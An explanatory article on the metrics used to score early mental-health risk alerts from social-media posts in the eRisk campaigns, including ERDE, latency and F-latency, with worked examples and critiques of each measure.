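# Early-risk detection metrics: how ERDE, latency and speed score the timing of mental-health alerts on social-media posts

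## How a screening system reads a person's posts and decides when to alert

Early risk detection means working out from a person's writing, post by post, whether they are at risk of something such as depression or self-harm, using as little of the writing as possible. On social media, a program estimates the risk from the posts so far, and after each new post it either raises an alert or waits. Researchers have devised several scores that rate both steps in a single number. The best known are ERDE (early risk detection error), which is the average penalty for wrong and late alerts, and the latency-weighted F score, which is an ordinary accuracy score reduced for lateness. Teams tune their systems to these scores and organisers rank systems by them, so it matters whether a system that scores well would actually help people at risk.

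Most of the results come from eRisk, a yearly evaluation campaign within CLEF, a European conference series on testing search and text-analysis systems. The organisers collect people's posting histories, withhold the labels, and let research teams run their programs on the posts. *eRisk 2024* (Parapar, Martín-Rodilla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the campaign began in 2017 with depression as its only task. Anorexia joined in 2018, self-harm ran from 2019 to 2021, and pathological gambling ran from 2021 to 2023. Depression returned in 2022. In 2025 the organisers began releasing whole discussion threads, including other people's posts, instead of only the posts of the person being screened. eRisk's *Call for Participation* for 2026, the tenth edition, keeps that format and has no self-harm task.

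Most of the evidence about these scores concerns depression. None of the eRisk tasks has asked systems to find people who went on to attempt suicide or die by it. The closest tasks cover self-harm, and their at-risk users are people who wrote that they had harmed themselves. Parapar and colleagues name alerts about suicidal thoughts as a possible use, but applying the scores to suicide screening means extrapolating from related conditions.

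### Two users, round by round

A *writing* is one post or comment by the person being screened. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2021* (Parapar, Martín-Rodilla and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that runs in *rounds*. In each round, a server sends the system the next writing of every user, and the system returns "alert" or "no alert" for each user, along with a number estimating the user's level of risk. The server waits for these answers before sending more writings. The system can change "no alert" to "alert" in any later round, but an alert is final, and the server ignores anything the system returns about that user afterwards. The *delay*, written *k*, is the number of writings the system has processed when it raises the alert.

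*Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026) shows how such a system processed several real users' posts, with one discussion thread per round. A language model turns the user's posts into numbers, and a classifier turns those into a probability of depression. A small second network, the *alert rule*, takes in that probability, its change since the last round, its highest value so far, the round number and the amount of text. It outputs a value between 0 and 1 that indicates whether to alert now. The system raises an alert once this value has been at least 0.5 for three rounds in a row, but never before round 5.

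One user was labelled depressed. The system issued no alert through round 8. At round 9 the value rose sharply, and a rule that acted on one high value would have alerted then. The value then fell, and the system kept waiting. The first three high values in a row came in rounds 12, 13 and 14, which triggered the alert at a delay of 14. The user's later posts could not affect the result.

For a typical control user, someone without the depression label, the value stayed between about 0.10 and 0.18, and the system answered "no alert" in every round. After each "no alert", the system can still raise an alert in a later round, so the user counts as correctly left alone only after the system has read their last post.

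For nine other control users, the value stayed above 0.90 throughout, and the system wrongly issued alerts at round 6 or 7. Chiu reports that these people wrote with empathy about depression, either other people's or their own past episodes, which may point to a problem with the labels. Even if a later post had made the mistake obvious, the system could not have withdrawn the alert.

Making alerts final is a choice in the design of the test. In practice, a human reviewer could dismiss an alert, but the test uses old posts, has no reviewer, and involves no contact with the user. Without a rule of this kind, a program could alert on everyone in round 1, withdraw most of the alerts later, and still get full credit for being early.

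### What waiting buys, and what it costs

More writing from a user usually gives a system better evidence of risk. In *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*, Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025) ranked users by the risk numbers that systems return in each round and scored the rankings with NDCG@100, which reaches 1 when at-risk users fill the top hundred places as fully as they can. The rankings of HIT-SCIR, the team with the best classification results that year, scored 0.58 after one round, about 0.84 after 100 and 0.90 after 1,000. But one run from another team, UET-Psyche-Warriors, fell from 0.43 to 0.11 between round 1 and round 100.

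While a system waits to alert, the person goes without help. *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use* (Losada and Crestani, 2016), which set up the task, describes a trade-off between early decisions and better informed ones, on the view that early help can reduce the harm.

The length of a round varies widely. The depressed users in the 2025 data took part in about 398 threads each over some 1,695 days, or roughly one thread every four days, so fifty rounds would take about seven months. The self-harm users in the 2021 data produced about 336 writings each over some 346 days, or close to one a day, so fifty rounds would take about seven weeks. These are rough estimates from group averages, and people post in bursts.

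No single waiting time suits every user. Chiu's system alerted on one depressed user at round 7 and on another, whose values stayed near the threshold for a long time, at round 18. For three more depressed users, the estimated probability of depression never passed 0.30 in hundreds of rounds, so waiting longer would not have helped that classifier detect them.

### Precision, recall and F1

At the end of a test, every user falls into one of four groups. An at-risk user who got an alert is a *true positive*, and one who never did is a *false negative*, or miss. A control user who got an alert is a *false positive*, or false alarm, and one who never did is a *true negative*. The *prevalence*, π, is the share of all users who are at risk.

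The table below shows the four counts for two versions of Chiu's system on the same 179 users, 20 of them depressed, so π = 20/179, or 11%. The "fixed" version alerted after three consecutive rounds at 0.5 or above. The "stepped" version alerted after a single reading, but required 0.85 in the first 20 rounds, 0.70 up to round 50 and 0.50 after that.

| | Fixed threshold | Stepped threshold |
|---|---|---|
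| True positives | 20 | 18 |
| False negatives (misses) | 0 | 2 |
| False positives (false alarms) | 17 | 13 |
| True negatives | 142 | 146 |
| Precision | 0.541 | 0.581 |
| Recall | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| F1 | 0.702 | 0.706 |
| Median round of alert | 6 | 14 |

*Precision* is the share of alerts that were right: true positives divided by all alerts, here 20/37 for the fixed version. *Recall* is the share of at-risk users who got an alert, here 20/20. *F1* combines the two as

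F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only if both are. Plain accuracy, the share of all users classified correctly, would be a poor guide with so few at-risk users. A system that never alerted on anyone would be right about 159 of the 179, or 89%, and would be useless.

None of these formulas includes the delay. The stepped version scores only slightly higher on F1 than the fixed one, although its median alert came eight rounds later. If the fixed version had made the same 37 alerts but made them all in the last round, only the bottom figure in its column would change. *Overview of eRisk 2018* (Losada, Crestani and Parapar, 2018) calls the standard measures "time-unaware" for this reason.

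*eRISK 2017* (Losada, Crestani and Parapar, 2017) reports that seven of the 30 runs submitted to the first edition of eRisk made no decision about any of the 401 users until they had the complete histories. Waiting that long may be a sound way to classify people, but it is not early detection, and F1 does not penalize the delay.

Precision depends on prevalence. A system that alerts on every user has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence. The 2025 test had 102 depressed users among 909, so such a system would have a precision of 0.11 and an F1 of 0.20. All five runs from one team, Capy-team, had exactly these scores.

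A decent system also loses precision when fewer people are at risk. The fixed version in the table raised false alarms on 17 of 159 control users, or 10.7%. If it kept that rate and its perfect recall while screening 10,000 people, 1% of them at risk, it would find all 100 at-risk people but raise about 1,060 false alarms on the other 9,900. Its precision would drop from 0.54 to about 0.09. At-risk users made up about 10 to 13% of users in the 2017, 2018 and 2025 depression tests and the 2021 self-harm test, and 19% in the 2019 and 2020 self-harm tasks combined. Precision figures from these tests do not apply to a population where risk is rarer.

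### Where the histories come from

The posts come from Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities by topic. Losada and Crestani also considered Twitter, but it limited how far back they could go in a person's history and restricted redistribution. On Reddit they could retrieve up to 1,000 posts and 1,000 comments per person, on all subjects, and share them with other researchers. Each item has a date and a text, and posts also have a title.

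To find depressed users, they searched for statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression" and checked the matches by hand. They accepted only explicit mentions of a diagnosis, so "I have depression" or "I am depressed" was not enough. They removed the post with the statement from each user's history so that a classifier couldn't simply learn the search phrase. They also dropped anyone with fewer than ten posts and comments.

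The control group is much larger than the depressed group. The first collection had 137 depressed users and 755 controls, and later editions were similar, with 152 at-risk users and 1,296 controls in the 2021 self-harm test. Most controls are random Reddit users, but Losada and Crestani also added people who were active in the depression community without being depressed themselves, many of them because a close relative was ill. These users are harder to distinguish from depressed users, so including them makes the test more realistic. They accepted that some people in each group would be mislabeled and expected the effect to be negligible. It is harder to say what a stated diagnosis can establish about *early* detection.

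### Weekly chunks and single writings

The round-by-round procedure dates from 2019. In 2017 and 2018, the organisers split each user's writings into ten equal chunks, from oldest to newest, and released one chunk a week. After each release, a system could label the user depressed or non-depressed, or wait for the next chunk. Both labels were final, and a system still waiting after the tenth chunk had to choose one. The later procedure does not allow a final non-depressed label.

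The delay was still measured in writings, but it could only increase by a whole chunk at a time. Losada and colleagues give the example of a user with 250 writings, split into chunks of 25. A decision after the second chunk has a delay of 50, even if the first three writings contained enough evidence to decide. The smallest possible delay therefore depended on how much a person had written, however good the system was. It was 1 for somebody with ten writings and 200 for somebody with 2,000. Dividing a history into tenths is also somewhat artificial, because nobody watching a live account knows how long the history will be.

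Releasing one writing at a time solved both problems. A system could now stop after any writing, and a delay of 3 meant three writings for every user.

In 2025 the unit of delay changed again, this time to threads. A thread in a depressed user's history held on average 65 comments of about 34 words each, counting everyone who took part. The same delay can therefore stand for very different amounts of reading in different editions. A delay of 8 meant about 200 words by one person in the 2021 self-harm test, but eight conversations and roughly 17,600 words in the 2025 depression test.

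## ERDE: the cost of a wrong or late alert

Losada and Crestani designed ERDE to account for delay, which F1 does not measure. ERDE assigns each user a cost based on what the system did about that user and when, then averages the costs over all users. Each cost lies between 0 and 1, so the average does too, and a lower score is better. Papers often print the score as a percentage, so 12.7% means 0.127.

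### Four outcomes and their costs

| Outcome for one user | Cost | Value in eRisk 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert on a control user (false alarm) | c_fp | 0.1296 |
| No alert on an at-risk user (miss) | c_fn | 1 |
| Alert on an at-risk user after k writings | lc_o(k) × c_tp | lc_o(k) × 1 |
| No alert on a control user | 0 | 0 |

Only the cost of a correct alert depends on the delay k. The factor lc_o(k), the *delay cost*, rises from about 0 for an early alert to 1 for a very late one. The setting o, the *deadline*, is the delay at which this factor reaches one half.

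A miss costs 1, and the other costs are relative to that. Losada and Crestani recommended setting c_tp equal to c_fn wherever late detection has severe consequences, so that a very late alert is as bad as none. Losada and colleagues did this for the 2017 campaign. In *Early Detection of Depression*, Cacheda, Fernandez and colleagues (2019) calculated that, on the 2017 test data, a hypothetical system that never alerts would get the same ERDE with deadline 5, 12.97%, as one that classifies every user perfectly but only after reading the last chunk.

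Treating a very late alert as equivalent to a missed case is a strong assumption. An alert after a suicide attempt comes too late to prevent it, but depression can last for years, so a late alert might still lead to treatment. A lower c_tp would give late alerts some credit.

The cost of a false alarm, c_fp, has to be well below 1, or a system may score best by never alerting. If false alarms and misses both had a cost of 1, a system that found ten at-risk users but raised eleven false alarms would score worse than one that never alerted. In 2017, 23 of the 30 runs raised more false alarms than correct alerts (precision below 0.5), so all 23 would have scored worse than staying silent. To avoid rewarding "trivial classifiers" that never alert, Losada and Crestani suggested setting c_fp to the share of at-risk users in the data. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early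 Depression Detection* (2019) gives the value for the 2017 test as 52/401, or about 0.13, which makes one miss count as much as 7.7 false alarms.

This rule is convenient, but it doesn't measure how much harm a false alarm does. The 2018 test had 79 depressed users among 820, so the same rule sets the cost of a false alarm at 0.096, and a miss counts more than ten times as much. The cost fell because the organisers had collected more control users for each depressed one, not because false alarms did less harm. Losada and Crestani said that the costs should depend on the application and on what each mistake leads to, and they offered prevalence only as an example.

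ERDE gives no penalty when a system correctly decides that a user is not at risk, however long the decision took. Losada and Crestani reasoned that people who are not at risk need no early intervention, so a system only has to filter them out. This works if control users are free of risk. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) describes a test in which the negative users already had some level of risk, and the task was to notice when somebody crossed a critical threshold. The paper suggests that this mismatch may help explain why most teams did badly on ERDE there.

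### How the delay cost grows

The delay cost is

lc_o(k) = 1 − 1/(1 + e^(k−o)),

where e is about 2.718. When the delay equals the deadline, the exponent is 0, e^0 is 1, and the cost is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The eRisk campaigns use deadlines of 5 and 50 writings and call the resulting scores ERDE5 and ERDE50.

| Delay k | Delay cost in ERDE5 | Delay cost in ERDE50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
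| 10 | 0.993 | 0.000 |
| 40 | 1.000 | 0.00005 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 60 | 1.000 | 0.99995 |

The cost stays near 0, climbs steeply around the deadline, and then stays near 1. It is 0.05 three writings before the deadline and 0.95 three writings after it. Almost all of the penalty builds up over about six writings, so "deadline", the term *A Text Classification Framework* uses for o, fits well. Under ERDE50, an alert at the 40th writing scores practically the same as one at the first, and an alert at the 60th scores practically the same as a miss.

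Changing o shifts the curve without stretching it. The penalty starts 45 writings later in ERDE50 than in ERDE5, but its slope at the deadline is exactly the same, even though Losada and colleagues describe ERDE50 as giving "smoother penalties".

Losada and Crestani took the idea of a delay penalty from a competition for systems that summarise breaking news. *TREC 2014 Temporal Summarization Track Overview* (Aslam, Diaz and colleagues, 2015) gives the formula. A system earned a credit of 1 for reporting a fact at the moment it appeared on Wikipedia, 0.5 for reporting it six hours later, and about 0.16 a day later. It could earn up to 2 for reporting the fact before Wikipedia did. ERDE has a steeper curve, counts writings instead of hours, and starts counting at the first writing in the data rather than at a dated event.

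### Twenty users, step by step

Suppose a test has 20 users, two of them at risk, so c_fp = 2/20 = 0.1. The system alerts on one at-risk user at the third writing and on the other at the twelfth. It also raises a false alarm on one of the 18 control users and no alert on the other 17.

For the first at-risk user, the ERDE5 cost is 1 − 1/(1 + e^(3−5)). Since e^(−2) is 0.135, this is 1 − 1/1.135, or 0.119. For the second, e^(12−5) is about 1,097, so the cost is 1 − 1/1,098, or 0.999. The other costs are in the list of outcomes.

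| User | Cost in ERDE5 | Cost in ERDE50 |
|---|---|---|
| At risk, alert at writing 3 | 0.119 | 0.000 |
| At risk, alert at writing 12 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Control, false alarm | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 17 other control users | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.218 | 0.100 |
| Average over 20 users | **0.061** | **0.005** |

The same decisions score twelve times worse under ERDE5 than under ERDE50, mostly because of one user, whose alert came at the twelfth writing and makes up 82% of the ERDE5 total. If the system had missed that user, the penalty would have been 1 instead of 0.999. Under ERDE50, both alerts are well within the deadline, and the whole score comes from the false alarm. ERDE50 would still have been 0.005 if the second alert had come as late as the 40th writing.

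For comparison, a system that never alerted would have two misses and score 2/20 = 0.1 under either deadline.

Which of the two scores is more sensible depends on how much the nine writings between the third and the twelfth matter. ERDE treats the delay the same whether it lasts about nine days, as it does at the average pace of the self-harm users in the 2021 data, or more than five weeks, as nine rounds would at the pace of the depressed users in the 2025 data.

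An ERDE value means little without its deadline, its costs and the prevalence of positive cases in the test set. The name can also refer to different formulas. *Cogniscope* (2025), a paper on cognitive decline, uses it for one that counts days and doesn't penalize false alarms.

### The first results

Losada and Crestani used ERDE to score nine simple methods. They trained a classifier on the words of 486 users, 83 of them depressed, and tested it on another 406, 54 of them depressed. The "First" methods read a fixed number of writings from each user before deciding, and "All" reads the complete history. The "Dynamic" methods run the classifier again after every writing and alert once its estimated probability of depression passes 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. After one writing, "Random" guesses and "Minority" alerts on everybody.

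| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall | ERDE5 | ERDE50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Minority | 0.23 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 11.6% | 13.0% |
| First 10 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 11.1% | 10.9% |
| First 100 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| First 500 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 6.6% | 6.2% |
| All | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Dynamic 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 6.0% | 5.3% |
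| Dynamic 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| Dynamic 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 8.1% | 7.8% |

Reading 100 or 500 writings before deciding gives the best F1, but Dynamic 0.5 gives the best ERDE. It raises more false alarms, but it finds more of the depressed users and can decide sooner for some than for others. Martínez-Castaño, Pichel and Losada (2020) repeated the comparison on the 2017 and 2018 eRisk data in *A Big Data Platform for Real Time Analysis of Signs of Depression*. Dynamic 0.5 had the lowest ERDE in both years, although other methods had a higher F1, and they chose it for their platform.

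One of the ERDE figures from 2016 can't be right. The reported ERDE50 of "Minority" is higher than its ERDE5, but a later deadline cannot increase the cost of a given set of alerts. In the 2020 repeat on the 2017 data, the equivalent method scores 11.3% on both.

A bigger problem is the cost of late alerts. The precision and recall of First 100 imply that it found 32 of the 54 depressed users, missed 22 and raised 18 false alarms. The misses add 22 to the total cost, and the false alarms add 18 × 0.133, or 2.4. Everybody in the collection had at least ten writings, so all 32 correct alerts came well after the ERDE5 deadline. If each late alert cost 1, the total would be 56.4, and the average over 406 users would be 13.9%. The published figure of 7.0% fits a cost of about 0.13 per late alert, the same as for a false alarm. The 2020 figures also fit this lower cost, even though Martínez-Castaño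 and colleagues write that "late detection equals to no detection". CiTIUS, the research centre in Santiago de Compostela that distributes the collection, offers the code for the 2016 experiments on request, which should settle the value of c_tp.

The choice of lateness cost matters a good deal. At the full cost, First 100 would do worse than never alerting, which would score 13.3% (54/406). Dynamic 0.5 would have an ERDE5 of roughly 12.4%, slightly worse than the 11.8% for alerting on everybody after one writing. It would still lead only on ERDE50, at about 7%.

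It also means that the 2016 figures aren't directly comparable with those from eRisk 2017, where c_tp was 1 and the best ERDE5 was 12.70%. In *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications*, Trotzek, Koitka and Friedrich (2018) add that the 2016 methods could decide after any single writing, while the 2017 systems had to wait for a whole chunk. They calculate that even perfect decisions after the first chunk would have scored 10.60%.

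### The case for explicit costs

ERDE is a sum of costs divided by the number of users, so a published score can be broken into its parts. In 2017, FHDOB, a run from FH Dortmund in Germany, had the lowest ERDE5, and UNSLA, a run from the Universidad Nacional de San Luis in Argentina, had the lowest ERDE50. The published precision, recall and F1 are enough to work out how many mistakes each run made. Subtracting the cost of those mistakes from the score leaves the cost of lateness.

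| | FHDOB | UNSLA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 24 | 41 |
| Misses, and their cost | 28 (28.0) | 11 (11.0) |
| False alarms, and their cost | 11 (1.4) | 45 (5.8) |
| Cost of lateness in ERDE5 | 21.5 | 37.9 |
| Cost of lateness in ERDE50 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| ERDE5 | 12.70% | 13.66% |
| ERDE50 | 10.39% | 9.68% |

UNSLA found 17 more depressed people than FHDOB, which reduced its penalty for misses by 17 points. Under ERDE5, a 16.4-point increase in lateness penalties cancelled almost all of this gain, because nearly all the correct alerts of both runs came after the deadline. UNSLA's additional false alarms added another 4.4 points. Under ERDE50, the extra lateness penalty was only 9.8 points, so UNSLA scored better overall.

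Losada and colleagues regard such differences as useful in practice. They argue that a mental health agency looking for a screening tool could set the penalties according to the consequences of late detection. An agency can also set the penalty for false alarms this way. With the deadline at 50, UNSLA beats FHDOB only if the penalty for a false alarm is less than about 0.21 of the penalty for a miss. An agency whose staff must follow up every alert can consider whether its own ratio is above or below that. F1 can't be adjusted this way because its formula weighs a false alarm and a miss equally.

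The other argument for ERDE is that each at-risk person has the same weight in the average, whether they wrote ten posts or two thousand, and any delay that crosses the deadline raises the score. The latency-weighted F score uses the median delay instead, so it doesn't change if the slowest alerts get slower.

Explicit penalties for wrong or late alerts can also guide the training of a system. *Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection* (2025) describes a language model trained on partial histories with ERDE as the objective. Standard training methods can't minimise ERDE directly because they need an error that changes smoothly with the model's output, so the training used a substitute that combined ordinary classification error with a harsh penalty for correct alerts past the deadline. The researchers then used ERDE itself, calculated on held-out users, to help choose the best version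 of the model.

An explicit cost still needs a good justification. eRisk 2017 based its false-alarm cost on the make-up of the dataset, not on an agency's estimate of harm. Losada and colleagues called that first evaluation tentative, and one of their aims was to identify the measure's flaws.

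## Latency, speed and the scores proposed to repair ERDE

Some teams in the first eRisk campaigns re-examined the results and found faults in ERDE. A few faults came from its steep penalty for delay, and others came from the organisers' release of each user's data in ten weekly chunks. Two teams published replacement metrics in 2018. eRisk adopted one of them, the latency-weighted F score, in 2019, with one change to its definition.

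### Why finding 18 people scored as well as finding 52

Trotzek and colleagues calculated what hypothetical systems would have scored on the 2017 test data. A system that classified all 401 users correctly after the first chunk would have an ERDE5 of 10.60%. A system that alerted on only 18 of the 52 depressed users at that point, and never on anyone else, would score 10.61%. The second system misses 34 depressed users and has an F1 of 0.51 instead of 1, but its ERDE5 is only 0.01 percentage points worse.

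The 18 are the depressed users who had written fewer than 100 posts and comments, so their first chunk held fewer than ten. The other 34 each had at least ten writings in their first chunk, and some had as many as 200. No system could alert on these 34 users with a delay below 10. The ERDE5 penalty at a delay of 10 is already 0.993, so finding them in the first week scored practically the same as missing them.

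ERDE50 does separate the two systems, scoring them 3.74% and 8.48%. But it has the same problem for users who wrote more than about 550 posts, because their first chunk ends after the 50-writing deadline.

The chunks also narrowed the range of possible scores. In 2017, a sensible system's ERDE5 could range from 10.60%, for perfect decisions in the first week, to 12.97%, for never alerting, a difference of only 2.4 points. The winning score of 12.70% was much closer to the score for never alerting than to the perfect score.

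The same fault appeared again in 2018. In *Word Embeddings and Linguistic Metadata at the CLEF 2018 Tasks*, Trotzek, Koitka and Friedrich (2018) calculated that finding 26 of the 79 depressed users in the first week would give an ERDE5 of 7.78%, the same as finding all 79. In the actual results, the UNSLA run and their own BCSGA run each alerted on 45 users in the first week, 20 of whom were depressed. Nine weeks later, UNSLA had found 25 depressed users and BCSGA had found 53, yet UNSLA still had the better ERDE5, 8.78% against 9.21%. Trotzek and colleagues attribute this to the different lengths of the users' histories, which determined whose alerts could come before the deadline.

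### Counting the share of a history

One way to repair this is to measure the delay as a share of what each person wrote. Loyola, Errecalde and colleagues (2017), in *Learning When to Classify for Early Text Classification*, were working on the general problem of assigning a document to a category as soon as possible. Their version of ERDE replaces the S-shaped delay cost with a straight line,

cost = k/o,

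where o no longer means a deadline but the total number of documents the user has. Losada, Crestani and Parapar, in *Early detection of risks on the Internet*, give an example that is useful here: a user with 150 writings, on whom a system alerts after the third chunk, at a delay of 45. Loyola's cost for that alert is 45/150, or 0.3. Under the original formula it would be 1.000 with a deadline of 5 and 0.007 with a deadline of 50.

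Trotzek and colleagues objected that the straight line has nothing to adjust. The cost starts to grow at the first writing, so no correct alert is ever free, and an agency cannot choose how much delay to tolerate. Their own proposal keeps ERDE's curve but feeds it a percentage:

cost = 1 − 1/(1 + e^(q−o)), with q = 100k/n,

where n is the number of writings in the user's whole history and o is now a percentage between 0 and 100. The table compares the two versions for a system that makes no mistakes but decides only after a given chunk of the 2017 test.

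| Score | Decides after chunk 1 | After chunk 2 | After chunk 5 | After chunk 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERDE5 | 10.60% | 12.00% | 12.85% | 12.97% |
| ERDE50 | 3.74% | 5.37% | 8.47% | 10.48% |
| Percentage version, o = 20 | 0.00% | 6.48% | 12.97% | 12.97% |
| Percentage version, o = 50 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 6.48% | 12.97% |

A system that makes every decision correctly in the first week now has an error of zero, however long the users' histories are. But the penalty for delay still rises steeply. With o set to 20, it goes from 0.05 for an alert after 17% of a user's history to 0.95 for one after 23%.

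The eRisk organisers rejected the percentage version for a different reason. Parapar and colleagues argue that a screening tool has to act on what a person has written so far, without knowing how much more they will write, so a score should not depend on the total. For example, a system might alert on two people at their tenth writing, on equally good evidence. One stops posting after 20 writings and the other continues to 1,000. With o at 20%, the first alert is penalised as heavily as a miss and the second receives no penalty, although the system could not have told the two people apart.

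Trotzek and colleagues designed the score for tests that release data in chunks. The comparison is fair within such a test because every team gets the same fraction of each history at the same time. eRisk stopped using chunks in 2019, which removed the main reason for using percentages.

Researchers still report results by percentage of a user's history when they want to know how much signal the early posts contain. *R-GCRED*, which presents a system for estimating depression risk, reports AUC on eRisk data after 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of each user's timeline. AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen depressed user gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen control user, rises from 0.75 to 0.81, 0.86 and 0.90. These results are informative about the data and the classifier, but they involve no decision to alert, and an agency could not follow an instruction to "alert at 10%" on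 a live account.

### Latency and a slower penalty

eRisk adopted the proposal that Sadeque, Xu and Bethard (2018) made in *Measuring the latency of depression detection in social media*. They had competed in 2017 with five runs from the University of Arizona. Sadeque's dissertation, *User Behavior in Social Media* (2019), includes this work and explains the complaints about ERDE at length.

Sadeque's main objection is to the jump in cost at the deadline, which might be justified if anyone knew how many posts it should take to detect depression, but nobody does. Sadeque also objects that the three error costs must be set by hand, with no guarantee that the values suit another task. For example, the eRisk organisers, Losada and colleagues, give a single false-alarm cost of 0.1296 in their account of the first two campaigns. They took it from the 2017 data, although the share of depressed users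 was smaller in the 2018 test.

The last complaint is that an ERDE value is hard to interpret. The best ERDE5 of 2017 was 12.70%, but a reader can't tell from that figure alone how many posts the system needed to raise an alert.

*Latency* is the median number of writings a system has read when it makes its decision about an at-risk user. A latency of 11 means that the system made half of these decisions by about the eleventh writing.

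To combine latency with accuracy, Sadeque, Xu and Bethard gave each decision a penalty between 0 and 1:

penalty(k) = −1 + 2/(1 + e^(−p(k−1))).

At the first writing, k − 1 is 0, the fraction is 2/2, and the penalty is −1 + 1 = 0. As k grows, the exponential term shrinks towards 0, the fraction approaches 2, and the penalty approaches 1. The curve is the upper half of ERDE's S-shape, stretched out, so it is steepest at the start and flattens from there. *Speed* is one minus the median penalty, and the final score is

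F-latency = F1 × speed.

The parameter p controls how fast the penalty grows. The proposed value makes the penalty reach one half at the median length of a user's history, which was 142 posts in the 2017 data. Setting the penalty to 0.5 at k = 142 gives e^(−141p) = 1/3, so p = ln 3/141, or about 0.0078. With this value, each additional post early in a user's history lowers the F1 by about 0.4%.

| Delay k | Penalty | Speed, if this is the median delay | Delay cost in ERDE50 |
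|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 11 | 0.039 | 0.961 | 0.000 |
| 31 | 0.116 | 0.884 | 0.000 |
| 45 | 0.170 | 0.830 | 0.007 |
| 55 | 0.208 | 0.792 | 0.993 |
| 142 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 400 | 0.915 | 0.085 | 1.000 |

This penalty rises by less than 0.04 between the 45th and the 55th writing, while the ERDE50 penalty goes from nearly zero to nearly its maximum.

Speed adds no information beyond latency. The penalty always grows with the delay, so the median penalty is the penalty at the median delay, or very close to it when an even number of users puts the median between two values. For example, any system with a latency of 11 has a speed of 0.961.

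### What the new scores changed

Sadeque, Xu and Bethard tested the measure on improved versions of their 2017 systems, using the 2017 test data. One was a support vector machine, a standard classifier that worked from a summary of all the posts so far. The other was a recurrent neural network, which processes posts in sequence. They tested several versions of each, some of which waited for several positive predictions in a row before alerting. The table shows only the two extremes, acting on the first prediction and waiting for the complete history. All the scores except latency are percentages.

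| System | ERDE5 | ERDE50 | F1 | Latency | F-latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, first prediction | 13.1 | 9.7 | 51.3 | 63.5 | 38.9 |
| Support vector machine, complete history | 13.2 | 11.7 | 45.4 | 199 | 16.0 |
| Neural network, first prediction | 12.5 | 9.4 | 33.5 | 9 | 32.3 |
| Neural network, complete history | 15.0 | 13.6 | 45.0 | 199 | 15.8 |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence for F-latency. When the support vector machine waited for the complete history, its latency tripled and it became less accurate. Its ERDE5 changed by only 0.1 points, while its F-latency fell by more than half.

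Sadeque makes a similar argument about the two systems that acted on the first prediction. Their ERDE scores are close, but one needed a median of 9 posts and the other 63.5, and the slower one was far more accurate. This comparison is less convincing because the wider gap between their F-latency scores does not in itself make F-latency a better measure. More importantly, the neural network is ahead on both versions of ERDE, while the support vector machine is ahead on F-latency. Deciding which ranking is right would require an outside standard, such as an estimate of the harm done by the extra false alarms, and the experiment did not have one. Readers can make that judgement from the F1 and latency figures side by side, without either combined score.

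Trotzek and colleagues pointed out that F-latency also counts writings in absolute terms, so chunked data should distort it too. It does, but the effect is smaller. The systems that waited for the complete history had a latency of 199 writings, which must be the median history length of the depressed users in the test. A perfect system that raised its alerts after the first chunk would therefore have had a median delay of about 20 writings, giving it a speed and an F-latency of about 0.93 out of 1.

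In the 2018 working notes, Trotzek and colleagues calculated both new scores for official runs in that year's depression task. They used the same rule as before to set p at 0.0051, based on a median of 216 writings per depressed test user. Each of the four runs below came first on at least one score.

| Run | ERDE5 | F-latency | Percentage ERDE, o = 20 | Percentage ERDE, o = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
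| UNSLA | **8.78%** | 0.25 | 7.45% | 6.96% |
| BCSGB | 9.50% | **0.52** | 7.17% | 5.04% |
| BCSGE | 9.52% | 0.43 | **6.16%** | 4.57% |
| UNSLD | 10.68% | 0.37 | 6.23% | **4.52%** |

UNSLA, the winner on ERDE5, had the lowest F-latency of the nine re-scored runs. UNSLD had the worst ERDE5 of the nine but came first on the percentage score with the later deadline, probably because it found 85% of the depressed users and that score allows more time for detection.

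Trotzek and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, since the BCSG runs were theirs and did better on most of the alternatives than on ERDE5. But anyone can repeat the arithmetic behind their case against ERDE5. The table is less useful for choosing a replacement, because the two repairs give different results from each other and from the original. Trotzek and colleagues suggested combining F-latency's slower penalty with the percentage-based delay.

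### The version eRisk uses

Since 2019, eRisk has reported latency, speed and F-latency alongside ERDE. Releasing one writing at a time removed the chunk problem for both ERDE and the latency-based measures. *Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection* still describes ERDE as one of the most popular measures in the field.

Parapar and colleagues see three advantages in F-latency: the penalty grows smoothly, a perfect system scores exactly 1, and the result is easier to interpret. They made one change, to which users count toward the median delay. Sadeque, Xu and Bethard included all at-risk users, even those the system had missed. For a missed user, the delay was the number of writings the system read before it classified them as "not depressed". eRisk includes only correctly alerted users, on the grounds that a missed user never generates an alert and so has no delay to measure.

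The choice of latency definition can change F-latency considerably. Suppose a test has two at-risk users, and a system alerts on one at the third writing, misses the other after reading all 200 of their writings, and raises one false alarm. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Under eRisk's definition, the latency is 3, the speed is 0.992 and F-latency is 0.50. Under the original definition, the latency is 101.5, the speed is 0.67 and F-latency is 0.34.

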